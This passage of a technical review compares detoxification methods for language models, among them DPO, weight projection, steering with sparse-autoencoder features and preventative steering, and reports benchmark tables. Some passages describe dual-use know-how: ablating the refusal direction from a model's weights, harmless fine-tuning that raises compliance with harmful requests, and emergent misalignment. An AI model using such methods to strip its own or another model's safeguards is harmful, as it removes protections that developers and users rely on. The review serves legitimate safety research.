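The method lowers a neuron's activation by 1% of its size if the neuron's value vector points towards the toxicity direction, and raises it by 1% if the vector points away. It changes only a chosen fraction of the neurons, starting with those that align best with the probe. Each cell below gives toxicity followed by F1.

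| Model | Original | DPO | Editing 55% of neurons | Editing 80% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 / 0.193 | 0.210 / 0.195 | 0.203 / 0.183 | 0.123 / 0.179 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 0.225 | 0.241 / 0.221 | 0.241 / 0.196 | 0.045 / 0.186 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 0.231 | 0.245 / 0.228 | 0.216 / 0.210 | 0.199 / 0.188 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 0.221 | 0.191 / 0.223 | 0.125 / 0.202 | 0.038 / 0.179 |

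Editing 55% of neurons reduced toxicity as much as DPO in Llama and more than DPO in the other three models. However, it lowered F1 by 5% to 13%, while DPO left F1 nearly unchanged. Editing 80% almost eliminated toxicity in Llama and Mistral but lowered F1 by up to 19%. Editing 55% of neurons hardly changed perplexity, while DPO raised it in all four models. Perplexity and F1 measure different things, so a developer who looked only at perplexity would miss the drop in F1. Yang and colleagues also seem to have picked the 55% setting from results on these same prompts, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

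The direction built from five vulgar and five friendly words also reduces toxicity here, though less efficiently. At 55% it left more toxicity than DPO in all four models. At 80% it left less than DPO in all of them, but Llama's log perplexity tripled from 1.94 to 5.82, which suggests badly damaged text.

### Whether DPO acts like a steering vector

Lee and colleagues found that the residual stream in layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium shifted in much the same direction for different prompts. This suggests a simpler description of DPO, as a steering vector that training has built into the weights. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *D-STEER*, whose title says that preference training teaches models "to Behave, not to Believe". *MetaSteer* (2026) writes the idea as

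h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + αd

where h₀(x) is the original model's activation for input x, d is a fixed direction and α is its strength. It also explains why this is only an approximation. The formula comes from comparing two candidate next tokens, and a different pair of tokens can call for a different direction. For longer continuations it holds exactly only at the point where the preferred and rejected texts first differ.

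Sepahvand and colleagues partially tested whether a single direction in each layer accounts for the drop in toxicity, although they were studying how well detoxification withstands tampering. They found the average difference between the original and detoxified models' activations in each layer, then removed that direction as the detoxified model generated text. If that direction accounted for the whole effect, removing it should have restored most of the toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, toxicity rose from 0.224 to 0.315, about a third of the way to the original 0.513. In Gemma-2B, it rose only from 0.244 to 0.248, compared with an original 0.486. A single direction per layer therefore captures some of what DPO does in the smaller model and very little in the larger one.

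### Acting on the training data instead

*IF-GUIDE* is meant to stop a model from learning to write toxic text, whereas DPO starts from a model that has already learned to. It uses influence functions, which estimate how giving more weight to a piece of training text would change what the trained model writes. Each token in the training data is scored by its influence on toxic continuations minus its influence on harmless ones. The subtraction matters because common tokens such as "the" affect almost everything. The method then selects the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the data.

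Deleting the most influential training examples had worked poorly in an earlier trial, so *IF-GUIDE* keeps the selected tokens and penalises the model for predicting them:

L = −Σ log P(xⱼ) + λ Σ log P(xₖ)

P is the probability the model assigns to a token given the preceding text. The sum over j covers the ordinary tokens and is the usual training loss. The sum over k covers the selected tokens, and the loss falls as they become less likely. λ is the strength of the penalty and was set to 1 in the experiments.

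The researchers trained several small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. For each prompt they generated 25 continuations and recorded the highest Detoxify score. For Pythia-1B, this maximum averaged 0.585 with ordinary training, 0.437 after DPO and 0.118 with *IF-GUIDE*. *IF-GUIDE* also made the model somewhat less fluent, raising perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2, compared with 19.1 for DPO. When used to fine-tune an existing model, it still cut toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9 and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

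The researchers took 426 prompts for which the ordinary Pythia-1B predicted a toxic next word, and applied the unembedding step after every layer to track the probability of toxic tokens. In both the ordinary and the DPO model, this probability began to rise at around layer 10. The two models differed only in the last three layers, where DPO reduced the final probability from 0.16 to 0.13. In the *IF-GUIDE* model, the probability never exceeded 0.004.

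This is good evidence that DPO can leave the build-up of toxic predictions in the middle layers almost intact. The contrast is this large partly because this DPO model removed only about a quarter of the toxicity, while the GPT-2 models above lost more than half. The *IF-GUIDE* model also kept some ability to produce toxic text. Adversarial prompts, which an algorithm had optimised to produce such text, succeeded 22% of the time against a Pythia-410M model trained with *IF-GUIDE*, compared with 39% to 43% for the ordinary and DPO versions.

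### How easily toxicity returns

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves harmful abilities "merely thinly masked". They suspect that this is a side effect of keeping the model fluent, because training that discourages large changes to the model tends to spread small ones throughout it. They also suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring the toxicity back, but they did not test this.

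Sepahvand and colleagues tested one kind of disturbance, brief further fine-tuning. When the new data included toxic text, toxicity in the DPO version of GPT-2 Medium rose from 0.224 to 0.357, undoing nearly half of the original improvement. In Gemma-2B it rose from 0.244 to 0.304, undoing about a quarter. Harmless data raised GPT-2 Medium's toxicity only to 0.237. For Gemma-2B, the published scores after harmless and toxic fine-tuning are identical on both test sets, which may be a copying error.

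Other researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can do more damage than this. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, studied Gemma, Llama and Phi models whose developers had already reduced their toxicity. Small amounts of fine-tuning on ordinary data significantly altered their toxicity, and the toxicity of versions that other people had fine-tuned and shared online was hard to predict. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), brief harmless fine-tuning raised a DPO-trained Llama 3.1's compliance with a set of harmful requests from zero to about 67%. These figures measure compliance rather than toxicity, and a model can comply with a harmful request in polite language.

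In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B on general questions with harmless answers, then asked the models for hate speech. Both models complied more often than before fine-tuning. Among the replies that complied, Mistral's became more toxic, with an average toxicity score of around 0.3, and some replies scored far higher. Llama's average changed much less.

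Their study also suggests why harmless data had so little effect on GPT-2 Medium. Llama was much less harmful after they fine-tuned it on answers it had written itself than after they fine-tuned it on answers written by people, so unfamiliar text seems to cause most of the increase in harmfulness. The harmless data that Sepahvand and colleagues used was the preferred half of the DPO pairs. GPT-2 had written this text, and the training had already made it more likely. A company that adapts a detoxified model to its own documents will usually train it on text that is new to the model.

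The damage varies between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the training data, the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, so testing one fine-tuned copy doesn't reliably show how safe another will be.

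## Changing the weights at the located features

DPO spreads small changes over most of the network. A developer who has located a toxicity feature can be more selective by deleting the feature's direction from the weights or by training only the components that carry it. The developer can also control the direction during fine-tuning so that the model does not learn to rely on it. All of these methods require access to the weights.

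### Projecting a direction out of the weights

If an MLP layer's value vectors are the columns of a matrix W and its neurons' activations form a list m, the layer's output is y = Wm + b, where b is a fixed offset, or bias, that some models include. Ablation removes the component of y along a direction v of length 1:

y − (v·y)v = (I − vvᵀ)y = (I − vvᵀ)Wm + (I − vvᵀ)b

Here I is the identity matrix, and vvᵀ is a matrix that keeps only a vector's component along v. The right-hand side is the original layer with W replaced by (I − vvᵀ)W and b replaced by (I − vvᵀ)b. Making these replacements once therefore gives the same output as ablating v from the layer's output at every token.

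The edit changes each value vector separately. With v = (0.8, 0.6), as in the earlier example, a value vector of (3, 1) has strength 3 along v. The edit changes it to (3, 1) − 3(0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to v, so the neuron can no longer add to the toxicity feature. Neurons that used to reduce the toxicity feature can no longer do so either.

To match run-time ablation throughout the model, a developer has to edit every component that writes to the residual stream: the embeddings, the attention heads and the MLP layers, including any biases. If the edit leaves one out, later layers can still read whatever that component writes along v. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses the equivalence between the full weight edit and run-time ablation to remove the direction behind a model's refusals.

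The edit can also remove only part of the direction. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), another study of refusal, replaces W with W − λvvᵀW, where λ sets how much to remove. With λ = 0.5, the value vector above would keep a strength of 1.5.

A developer can instead edit the matrix that reads the direction. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, reduce the toxic component of the last residual stream vector just before unembedding. If U is the unembedding matrix, P keeps the toxic component and β is the strength, then

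U[(I − βP)x] = [U(I − βP)]x

so changing the activations has the same effect as changing U. Singh and colleagues nevertheless argue for changing the activations, because projections are a small subset of all possible edits to U and leave any vector without a toxic component untouched. This is a good argument against letting training alter U freely, but it doesn't apply to the specific edit U(I − βP), which gives identical outputs. A practical difference is that many models use the same matrix for unembedding and for the input embeddings, so editing it would change how the model reads text as well.

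### GLOSS: one toxic subspace for all layers

Removing a single direction or a few neurons may not be enough. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, switched off the 500 value vectors that best matched a toxicity probe. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, because combinations of the remaining vectors could still produce toxic text. Their method, GLOSS, removes a subspace, which is a set of directions together with all their combinations. It has three steps and involves no training:

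1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and subtract the MLP outputs within each pair. In each layer, use singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences vary most.
2. Unembed every direction and calculate what share of its top tokens appears on a list of bad words. Keep the directions whose share is well above average.
3. Combine the kept directions from all layers into a few perpendicular ones, v₁ to vᵣ. Then replace W with (I − P)W in the MLP layers chosen for editing, where P = Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

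The second step is there because most layers give poor candidates. In GPT-2 Medium, the top direction in layer 14 unembeds to swear words, but the one in the last layer unembeds to "and", "the" and "a". Skipping the ranking step raised toxicity in Qwen3-8B from 0.253 to 0.298 and perplexity from 11.38 to 15.24.

Duan and colleagues believe that the layers share one toxic subspace. As evidence, they multiplied a middle-layer direction by 100 and added it to the average activations of other layers, and the results unembedded to swear words. This is a weak test, because a large enough vector dominates the sum, which then unembeds to that vector's words at any layer. The similarity between layers is better evidence, but it is mixed, since the toxic directions of some neighbouring layers are almost identical while others differ considerably.

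The table gives average Detoxify scores for the first 10 tokens after each of the 1,199 hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. ProFS is an earlier projection method that finds a separate subspace for each layer.

| Model | Original toxicity | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS | Perplexity, original to GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.368 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 11.85 to 14.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 10.60 to 11.38 |
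| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 9.67 to 10.14 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 13.24 to 14.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 9.71 to 11.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 15.76 to 17.37 |

GLOSS had the lowest toxicity of these methods in every model, cutting it by 38% to 54%. In a control, removing a random subspace of the same size left toxicity almost unchanged (0.462 in Qwen3-8B and 0.413 in Llama-3.1-8B) and raised perplexity more than GLOSS did. The reduction therefore depends on which subspace is removed rather than on general damage to the model.

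GLOSS's advantage over DPO is less certain. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, DPO with 2,000 training pairs cut toxicity in Llama-3.1-8B by 36%, compared with 43% for GLOSS. Yang and colleagues used more data for DPO and cut the same model's toxicity by 51%, although they scored 20 tokens per prompt instead of 10. A simpler method, in which the model checked its own output and tried again if the text seemed harmful, also came close to GLOSS. Its toxicity scores ranged from 0.242 to 0.304 across the six models, with perplexity almost unchanged.

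GLOSS made the text less relevant to the prompt. In Qwen3-14B, the output's similarity score with a Wikipedia text on the prompt's subject fell from 0.486 to 0.378 after GLOSS and to 0.432 after DPO.

The subspaces have only 5 to 14 directions, in models whose residual vectors have 2,560 to 5,120 numbers. Most of the leading directions correspond to swear words and sexual terms, as expected from a ranking based on bad words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the second direction also promotes "male" and "female", so removing it could make the model worse at writing ordinary medical or biological text. This harm would barely change average perplexity over Wikipedia articles.

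Published examples show that the edit can change the wording without changing the attitude. Given a prompt beginning "Get your head out of your", the edited Qwen3-14B continued with "your posterior and get to work!" and scored 0.011. The edited Qwen3-8B repeated one harmless sentence several times and scored 0.012.

GLOSS also leaves the attention heads and embeddings unedited, so it does not meet the condition for exactly matching run-time ablation. The unedited heads could matter, because Wang and colleagues had lowered LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity by silencing attention heads alone.

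### TRNE and rank-one edits

A rank-one edit replaces W with W + ukᵀ, where u is a column vector and kᵀ is a row vector. Projecting out a single direction v is a special case, with u = −v and kᵀ = vᵀW. Any rank-one edit changes the layer's output only along u, and only when the incoming activations have a component along k. A developer could use this to change how the layer responds to toxic input while leaving its response to most other text unchanged.

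Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, introduce TRNE, a method of this kind. It compares activations on toxic and neutral prompts to find the layers and neurons that differ most, then applies small rank-one edits without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training. A companion method, Meow2X, scales activations during generation instead. Across five models, two benchmarks and 90 configurations, Beniwal and Singh found that toxicity fell consistently and language modelling quality was preserved. They scored outputs with two safety evaluators and concluded that a single evaluator systematically underestimates toxicity, whereas Duan and colleagues relied mainly on one, Detoxify.

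The two studies disagree about where toxicity is. Beniwal and Singh found it concentrated in the early MLP layers, while Duan and colleagues found the clearest toxic directions in the middle ones. This may be partly because the first study compared responses to toxic and neutral prompts, while the second looked for directions that promote toxic words. As Arad and colleagues found for SAE features, the parts of a model that respond to a concept often come earlier than the parts that produce it. Early layers are also risky to edit. In Qwen3-14B, projection from the early layers onwards reduced toxicity sharply but severely worsened perplexity, and starting between layers 8 and 16 gave a better balance.

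### Training only the chosen attention heads

The PNS scores that Wang and colleagues used to choose attention heads can also serve as a training objective. In PNS-guided fine-tuning, only the projection weights of the chosen heads change, so as to maximise

Σ log PNS(head) − λD

where the sum runs over those heads, D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B in this way for five passes through the data, then measured toxicity on ToxiGen with and without steering. The untrained, unsteered model scored 0.250.

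| Heads | Fine-tuning only | Steering only | Fine-tuning and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.220 | 0.238 | 0.201 |
| 36 | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.169 |

Fine-tuning alone had a modest effect. The largest drop in toxicity, 0.030 with 18 heads, is smaller than the ±0.034 variation in the original model's score, and training 36 heads helped less. Perplexity stayed close to the original 13.0, at 12.6 with 18 heads and 13.6 with 36. Fine-tuning accounts for about 61% of the combined reduction with 18 heads, but only 24% with 36, where the combined reduction was largest. Wang and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning accounts for most of the available safety gain therefore fits the 18-head result but not the 36-head result.

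Wang and colleagues also say that the method permanently "unlearns" toxic representations, but the training objective doesn't support that description. A head's PNS score goes up when its output becomes a better predictor of toxicity. No term in the objective makes toxic text less likely, and the penalty D keeps the model's predictions close to what they were. Training should therefore concentrate information about toxicity in the chosen heads, which is the aim they describe elsewhere in the paper. Their plot of one head's activations fits this account. Toxic and non-toxic texts lie further apart after training, whereas they should have moved closer together if the head had lost the information.

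Concentrating toxicity in the trained heads could still be useful if it gives steering a clearer target. Adding fine-tuning to steering lowered toxicity by a further 0.037 with 18 heads and 0.014 with 36. Silencing the trained heads would test more directly whether training concentrates toxicity in them. If it does, toxicity should fall further than the 0.209 reached by silencing 36 heads in the untrained model.

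### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Projection and PNS-guided training are meant to make an existing model less toxic. Developers also need to stop a model from learning toxic behavior when they fine-tune it for another purpose, for example on customer service conversations that include some abuse. Two methods from 2025 use a located direction to do this: concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from Casademunt and colleagues, and preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues developed at Anthropic.

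CAFT projects the unwanted concept out of the residual stream while the model is training. If P keeps the unwanted component, the later layers receive h′ = (I − P)h instead of h. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss L, which measures how the loss would respond to small changes. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂h = (I − P) ∂L/∂h′

so the gradient at that point has no component along the unwanted directions. Writing more of the concept there cannot reduce the loss, which leaves training no reason to make the model do so. Once training is over, the developer switches the projection off.

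This can remove something the task needs. A model learning to moderate comments, for instance, has to recognise insults. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes changing the weight gradients instead, so that the model keeps the concept available in its activations but avoids learning a misleading link between the concept and the task.

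The model may also learn the unwanted behaviour through directions that the projection doesn't cover. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this possibility deliberately, ablating all the known refusal directions during training so that new refusal mechanisms can emerge. If toxic text helps a model fit its fine-tuning data, CAFT could accidentally lead to new mechanisms for toxicity in the same way.

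### Adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training, which looks like the opposite of CAFT. The direction is a persona vector, a difference of mean activations for a character trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. To build it, researchers have the model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one instructing it to show the trait and the other instructing it to be helpful. During training, they replace every activation h at the chosen layer with h + αe, where e is the persona vector and α is the strength. They stop adding the vector after training.

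A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the training text is easiest to predict when the unwanted feature has a strength of 3, and the model starts at 0. Training then changes the weights to make up the difference.

| Added during training | Learned by the weights | Strength after the vector is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | 3 |
| +3 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | +6 | 6 |

Adding 3 supplies the trait from outside, so training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this explanation. If the added amount is larger than needed to fit the data, training changes the weights to offset the excess, and the finished model leans away from the trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The last row shows why subtracting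 the vector during training would be a mistake. The weights would change to compensate, and the trait would be stronger once the subtraction stopped. Real training won't balance this neatly, but the effects should have the same signs.

Kaczér and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers in one field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four such datasets, with an "evil" vector at α = 5. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. The first two result columns give the percentage of harmful answers to general questions, and the last two give it for questions in the field of the training data.

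| Training data | General, ordinary fine-tuning | General, preventative steering | Same field, ordinary fine-tuning | Same field, preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.08 | 51.60 | 51.28 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 1.00 | 22.73 | 3.93 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 0.17 | 51.73 | 29.67 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 1.75 | 16.83 | 6.17 |

The method removed an average of 97% of the general harm, and the answers were more coherent than after ordinary fine-tuning. It was much less reliable within the field of the training data. For code, the model learned the harmful behaviour almost as fully as it did without steering. A company whose customer service data contains abuse could therefore get a model that is polite in general conversation but still abusive in customer service.

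With preventative steering, the model still learned harmless tasks through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns from fixed text. On questions in Faroese, accuracy was 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without. The method failed in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Training without steering raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66% to 91%, but training with the "evil" vector at α = 5 lowered it to 38%, probably because the vector spoils the attempts the model learns from. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering during reinforcement learning for the opposite purpose, to make a trait persist after training.

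Developers can get similar protection without a direction. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary instruction data into the training set, choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This removed 94% of the general harm on average, and the model could still learn the task in its own field. They judged this the best method overall, although it produced more incoherent answers than preventative steering.

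*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT and preventative steering in nine experiments with models from several families. In one, the training data taught a safety-trained model to write in capital letters and to produce hate speech, and the aim was for it to learn only the capitals. Preventative steering worked. Instructing the model to write hate speech during training, in the hope that it would not do so without the instruction, failed because the model refused. Averaged over the nine experiments, preventative steering struck a better balance than CAFT between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one, but the uncertainty was large.

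Riché and colleagues' own method applies the same idea with weights instead of a vector. They train a small add-on to produce the unwanted trait, keep it attached and frozen while fine-tuning the model, and then remove it. The method also suppressed hate speech, and it worked in one experiment on sycophancy where both CAFT and preventative steering failed.

### Requirements and reversal

| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Known or likely damage | How to undo it |
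|---|---|---|---|
| GLOSS | 500 sentence pairs and a list of bad words | Perplexity up by 5% to 18%; less relevant text | Restore the original MLP weights |
| TRNE | Toxic and neutral prompts | Little loss of language modelling quality | Subtract the added matrices |
| PNS-guided fine-tuning | Texts labelled for toxicity; a short training run | Perplexity between 3% lower and 4% higher | Restore the weights of the trained heads |
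| CAFT | Directions for the unwanted concept; control of the fine-tuning run | Can hide information that the task needs | Return to the model from before fine-tuning |
| Preventative steering | A persona vector, which takes under an hour on one GPU; control of the fine-tuning run | Can block learning, especially in reinforcement learning | Return to the model from before fine-tuning |

Developers who keep a copy of the original weights can reverse any of these changes. Without a copy, they can reverse only some of them. Full projection deletes one number per neuron, the component of its value vector along v, and that number can't be recovered from the edited weights. A partial projection with λ below 1 only shrinks the number, so anyone who knows v and λ can restore it by multiplying the edited matrix by I + (λ/(1 − λ))vvᵀ. With λ = 0.5, this doubles the component along v, so the component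 that had dropped from 3 to 1.5 returns to 3.

The behaviour can also return while the edit stays in place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studied how further fine-tuning affected five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, after directions for refusal and brevity had been edited in their weights. Its subtitle gives the result as "Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal". The experiments did not involve toxicity, but they suggest that after fine-tuning an edited model, developers should measure the toxicity of its text again rather than only check that the direction is still missing from the weights.

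## Suppressing a feature direction while the model writes

Suppression during generation leaves the weights unchanged. For each token the model generates, added code changes the residual stream vector x at a chosen layer and passes the result to the remaining layers. Developers can set a different strength for each request or switch the suppression off.

### Three ways to change the vector

Steering subtracts a fixed amount of the feature direction, while ablation and SAE zeroing subtract only as much as they measure in x:

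steering: x′ = x − αv

ablation: x′ = x − (v·x)v

SAE zeroing: x′ = x − h_f(x)v_f

Here v has length 1, h_f(x) is the activation of SAE feature f, and v_f is its decoder vector.

Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8) and a token has x = (4, 2). The toxicity feature has a strength of v·x = 2.4 + 1.6 = 4. Ablation gives (4, 2) − 4(0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along v. Steering with α = 6 overshoots zero, giving (0.4, −2.8) with a strength of −2.

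The two operations differ even more on harmless text. A token with x = (4, −3) has no toxic component, because 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Ablation leaves it unchanged, while steering with α = 6 moves it to (0.4, −7.8), giving it a toxic component of −6. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, warn that a constant shift like this can move activations outside the range they had during training, which can weaken both the suppression and the model's general performance.

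Because steering subtracts the same αv at every token, a developer could build it into the model permanently as a fixed offset to the layer's output. SAE zeroing can't be reduced to a fixed offset because the amount it subtracts depends on the text.

### Why the SAE's reconstruction error matters

An SAE rebuilds x only approximately. If e is the reconstruction error, then

x = x̂ + e, where x̂ = Σ hᵢ(x)vᵢ + b_dec

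Setting entry f to zero removes h_f(x)v_f from x̂. If the code passed on only this edited reconstruction, the later layers would also lose e, the part of x that the SAE failed to capture. Adding e back gives x̂ − h_f(x)v_f + e, which equals x − h_f(x)v_f, the formula above.

The SAE's reconstruction error can be large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dropping the error could therefore remove up to about a third of the variation at every token, toxic or not. If the code keeps the error, the activations stay unchanged at tokens where the feature is inactive.

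Zeroing an SAE feature may leave some of the direction behind, because an SAE measures a feature with one vector and writes it with another. If the SAE gave the token x = (4, 2) an activation of 3 instead of 4, zeroing would produce (2.2, −0.4), which still has a strength of 1 along v.

*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) gives a more general formula for a set S of features:

x′ = x − α Σ h_q(x)v_q

The sum runs over the features q in S. Setting α to 1 zeroes them all, and setting it to 2 reverses their contributions. Clamping instead sets a feature f to a chosen value c, so that x′ = x + (c − h_f(x))v_f. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that clamping steered models less well on average than adding the decoder direction, although it worked much better on the 9B Gemma model than on the 2B model.

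### Detoxification before SAEs

Several groups had suppressed toxicity during generation without SAEs. In *DeStein*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 Large write 10,000 statements, kept the 500 most toxic, and asked GPT-4 for polite versions with the same meaning. Using 20 of these pairs, they subtracted each attention head's mean activation on toxic text from its mean on non-toxic text, and added the difference to the head's output. They added a larger multiple for heads whose activations separated the two kinds of text more accurately. The highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt fell from an average of 0.557 to 0.203, while perplexity rose from 27 to 38.

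*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduced AurA, a method that acts on individual neurons. AurA treats each neuron outside the attention blocks as a toxicity detector and measures how well its activations separate toxic comments from harmless ones. It then multiplies the output of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by 2(1 − AUROC), so a perfect detector's output becomes zero and a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its output. In Mistral-7B, AurA lowered toxicity from 0.380 to 0.173 and raised perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96. Setting the best detectors to zero lowered Mistral's toxicity further, to 0.103, but in MPT-7B it lowered toxicity only from 0.333 to 0.290, while AurA lowered it to 0.187. Zeroing too many neurons made both toxicity and perplexity much worse. The choice of neurons mattered, since dampening random ones raised perplexity and hardly changed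 toxicity.

AurA's successor is activation transport, which Rodríguez and colleagues, including several members of the AurA team, developed at Apple. For each number a in the chosen activations, it fits a line that maps the values seen on toxic text onto those seen on non-toxic text:

a′ = (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β)

Here ω and β define the line, and λ sets the strength from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full mapping). Suppose a takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on toxic text, and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on non-toxic text. The averages are 4 and 1, so a constant shift subtracts 3 and gives −1, 1 and 3, two of which lie outside the non-toxic range. The fitted line has ω = 0.25 and β = 0, and it gives exactly the non-toxic values.

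Rodríguez and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier marked as toxic, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, toxic | Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, toxic | Llama-3-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.17% | 53.1% | 5.80% | 65.3% |
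| AurA | 2.12% | 53.0% | 1.90% | 65.5% |
| Constant shift by the difference of means | 0.54% | 51.6% | 1.38% | 64.7% |
| Activation transport | 0.56% | 51.3% | 1.35% | 64.5% |

Activation transport reduced toxic continuations by a factor of 7.5 in Gemma and 4.3 in Llama. The constant shift did about as well, so fitting a line helped little with toxicity despite its theoretical advantage. AurA reduced toxicity less but barely changed MMLU scores.

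### Steering GPT-2 and Gemma with SAE features

Goyal and colleagues published the first systematic study of SAE-based detoxification in May 2025 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They worked on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They used the three to eight features per layer that they had found with a string of profanity and checked by hand, and compared ablation with three kinds of steering.

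The amount of steering depends on how active a feature can become. For feature f, α_f is the feature's maximum activation on the SAE's training data, multiplied by a steering strength between 0.5 and 2.5. If the maximum were 4, for example, a strength of 1.5 would subtract 6v_f, as in the two-number example. A mask M, which is either 0 or 1, decides whether to steer token j:

x′ⱼ = xⱼ − M α_f v_f

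- In constant steering, M is always 1. Goyal and colleagues tried one feature at a time and reported the most effective one.
- In per-input steering, M is 1 for the whole text if w_f·x > θ for any token in it. Here w_f is the feature's row of the encoder matrix and θ is a threshold. If several features pass the threshold, the method uses the most active one.
- In per-token steering, M is 1 only for tokens that pass the threshold themselves. The method subtracts every feature that passes.

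They set θ to 0.1. Values up to 0.9 gave no significantly different results.

Goyal and colleagues measured toxicity with Detoxify on the usual 1,199 hard prompts. They measured fluency by having GPT-4o mini rate 250 continuations as incoherent, somewhat incoherent or coherent.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Toxicity down by about 0.14; moderate effect on fluency | Toxicity down by 0.05 to 0.08; moderate effect on fluency |
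| Constant steering | Toxicity near zero at strengths 2 and 2.5 in layer 5; nearly all text incoherent from strength 1.5 | Toxicity down to 0.11 at strength 2.5; fluency stable |
| Per-input steering | Weaker than constant steering; more text stays partly fluent | Nearly as effective as constant steering; more incoherent text at strength 2.5 in layer 20 |
| Per-token steering | Toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than with per-input steering; more text stays partly fluent | Best conditional method in layer 20, but weaker than per-input steering in layer 10 |

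Ablation reduced toxicity less than DPO did in both models. In Gemma, it also did worse than LM-Steer, which steers through the model's word embeddings. Constant steering at high strengths beat all five alternatives: DPO, ordinary fine-tuning, LM-Steer, the projection method ProFS, and a prompt asking for non-toxic text. The prompt was a weak baseline because neither model had been trained to follow instructions.

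Yang and colleagues measured a toxicity of 0.488 for the unmodified Gemma on the same prompts, so 0.11 is a reduction of more than three quarters, with little loss of fluency. GPT-2's near-zero scores are much weaker evidence that suppression works, because nearly all of its text was garbled. A developer using GPT-2 would have to keep the strength below 1.5.

The choice of feature made a large difference. The results above come from the features that responded to the most tokens in the profanity string. When Goyal and colleagues instead chose from the features that responded most strongly, constant steering at strength 2.5 in layer 10 of Gemma left toxicity at 0.32 rather than 0.11. They picked the best feature by its effect on the test prompts, so the reported reductions may be somewhat larger than a developer would get on new prompts.

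They also steered Gemma-2-2B-it, the version trained to follow instructions, using SAEs from the original Gemma. Its toxicity was 0.31 without steering. Constant steering lowered this by up to 0.13 when applied at layer 10 and up to 0.19 at layer 20. Developers may therefore not need to train new SAEs after instruction training.

### Why ablating a feature does less than subtracting it

SAE features are inactive on most tokens. Goyal and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of activations were above zero for the best features in layer 10 of each model. Ablating a feature therefore makes a change only at the tokens where it is active, unlike constant steering, which makes a change at every token.

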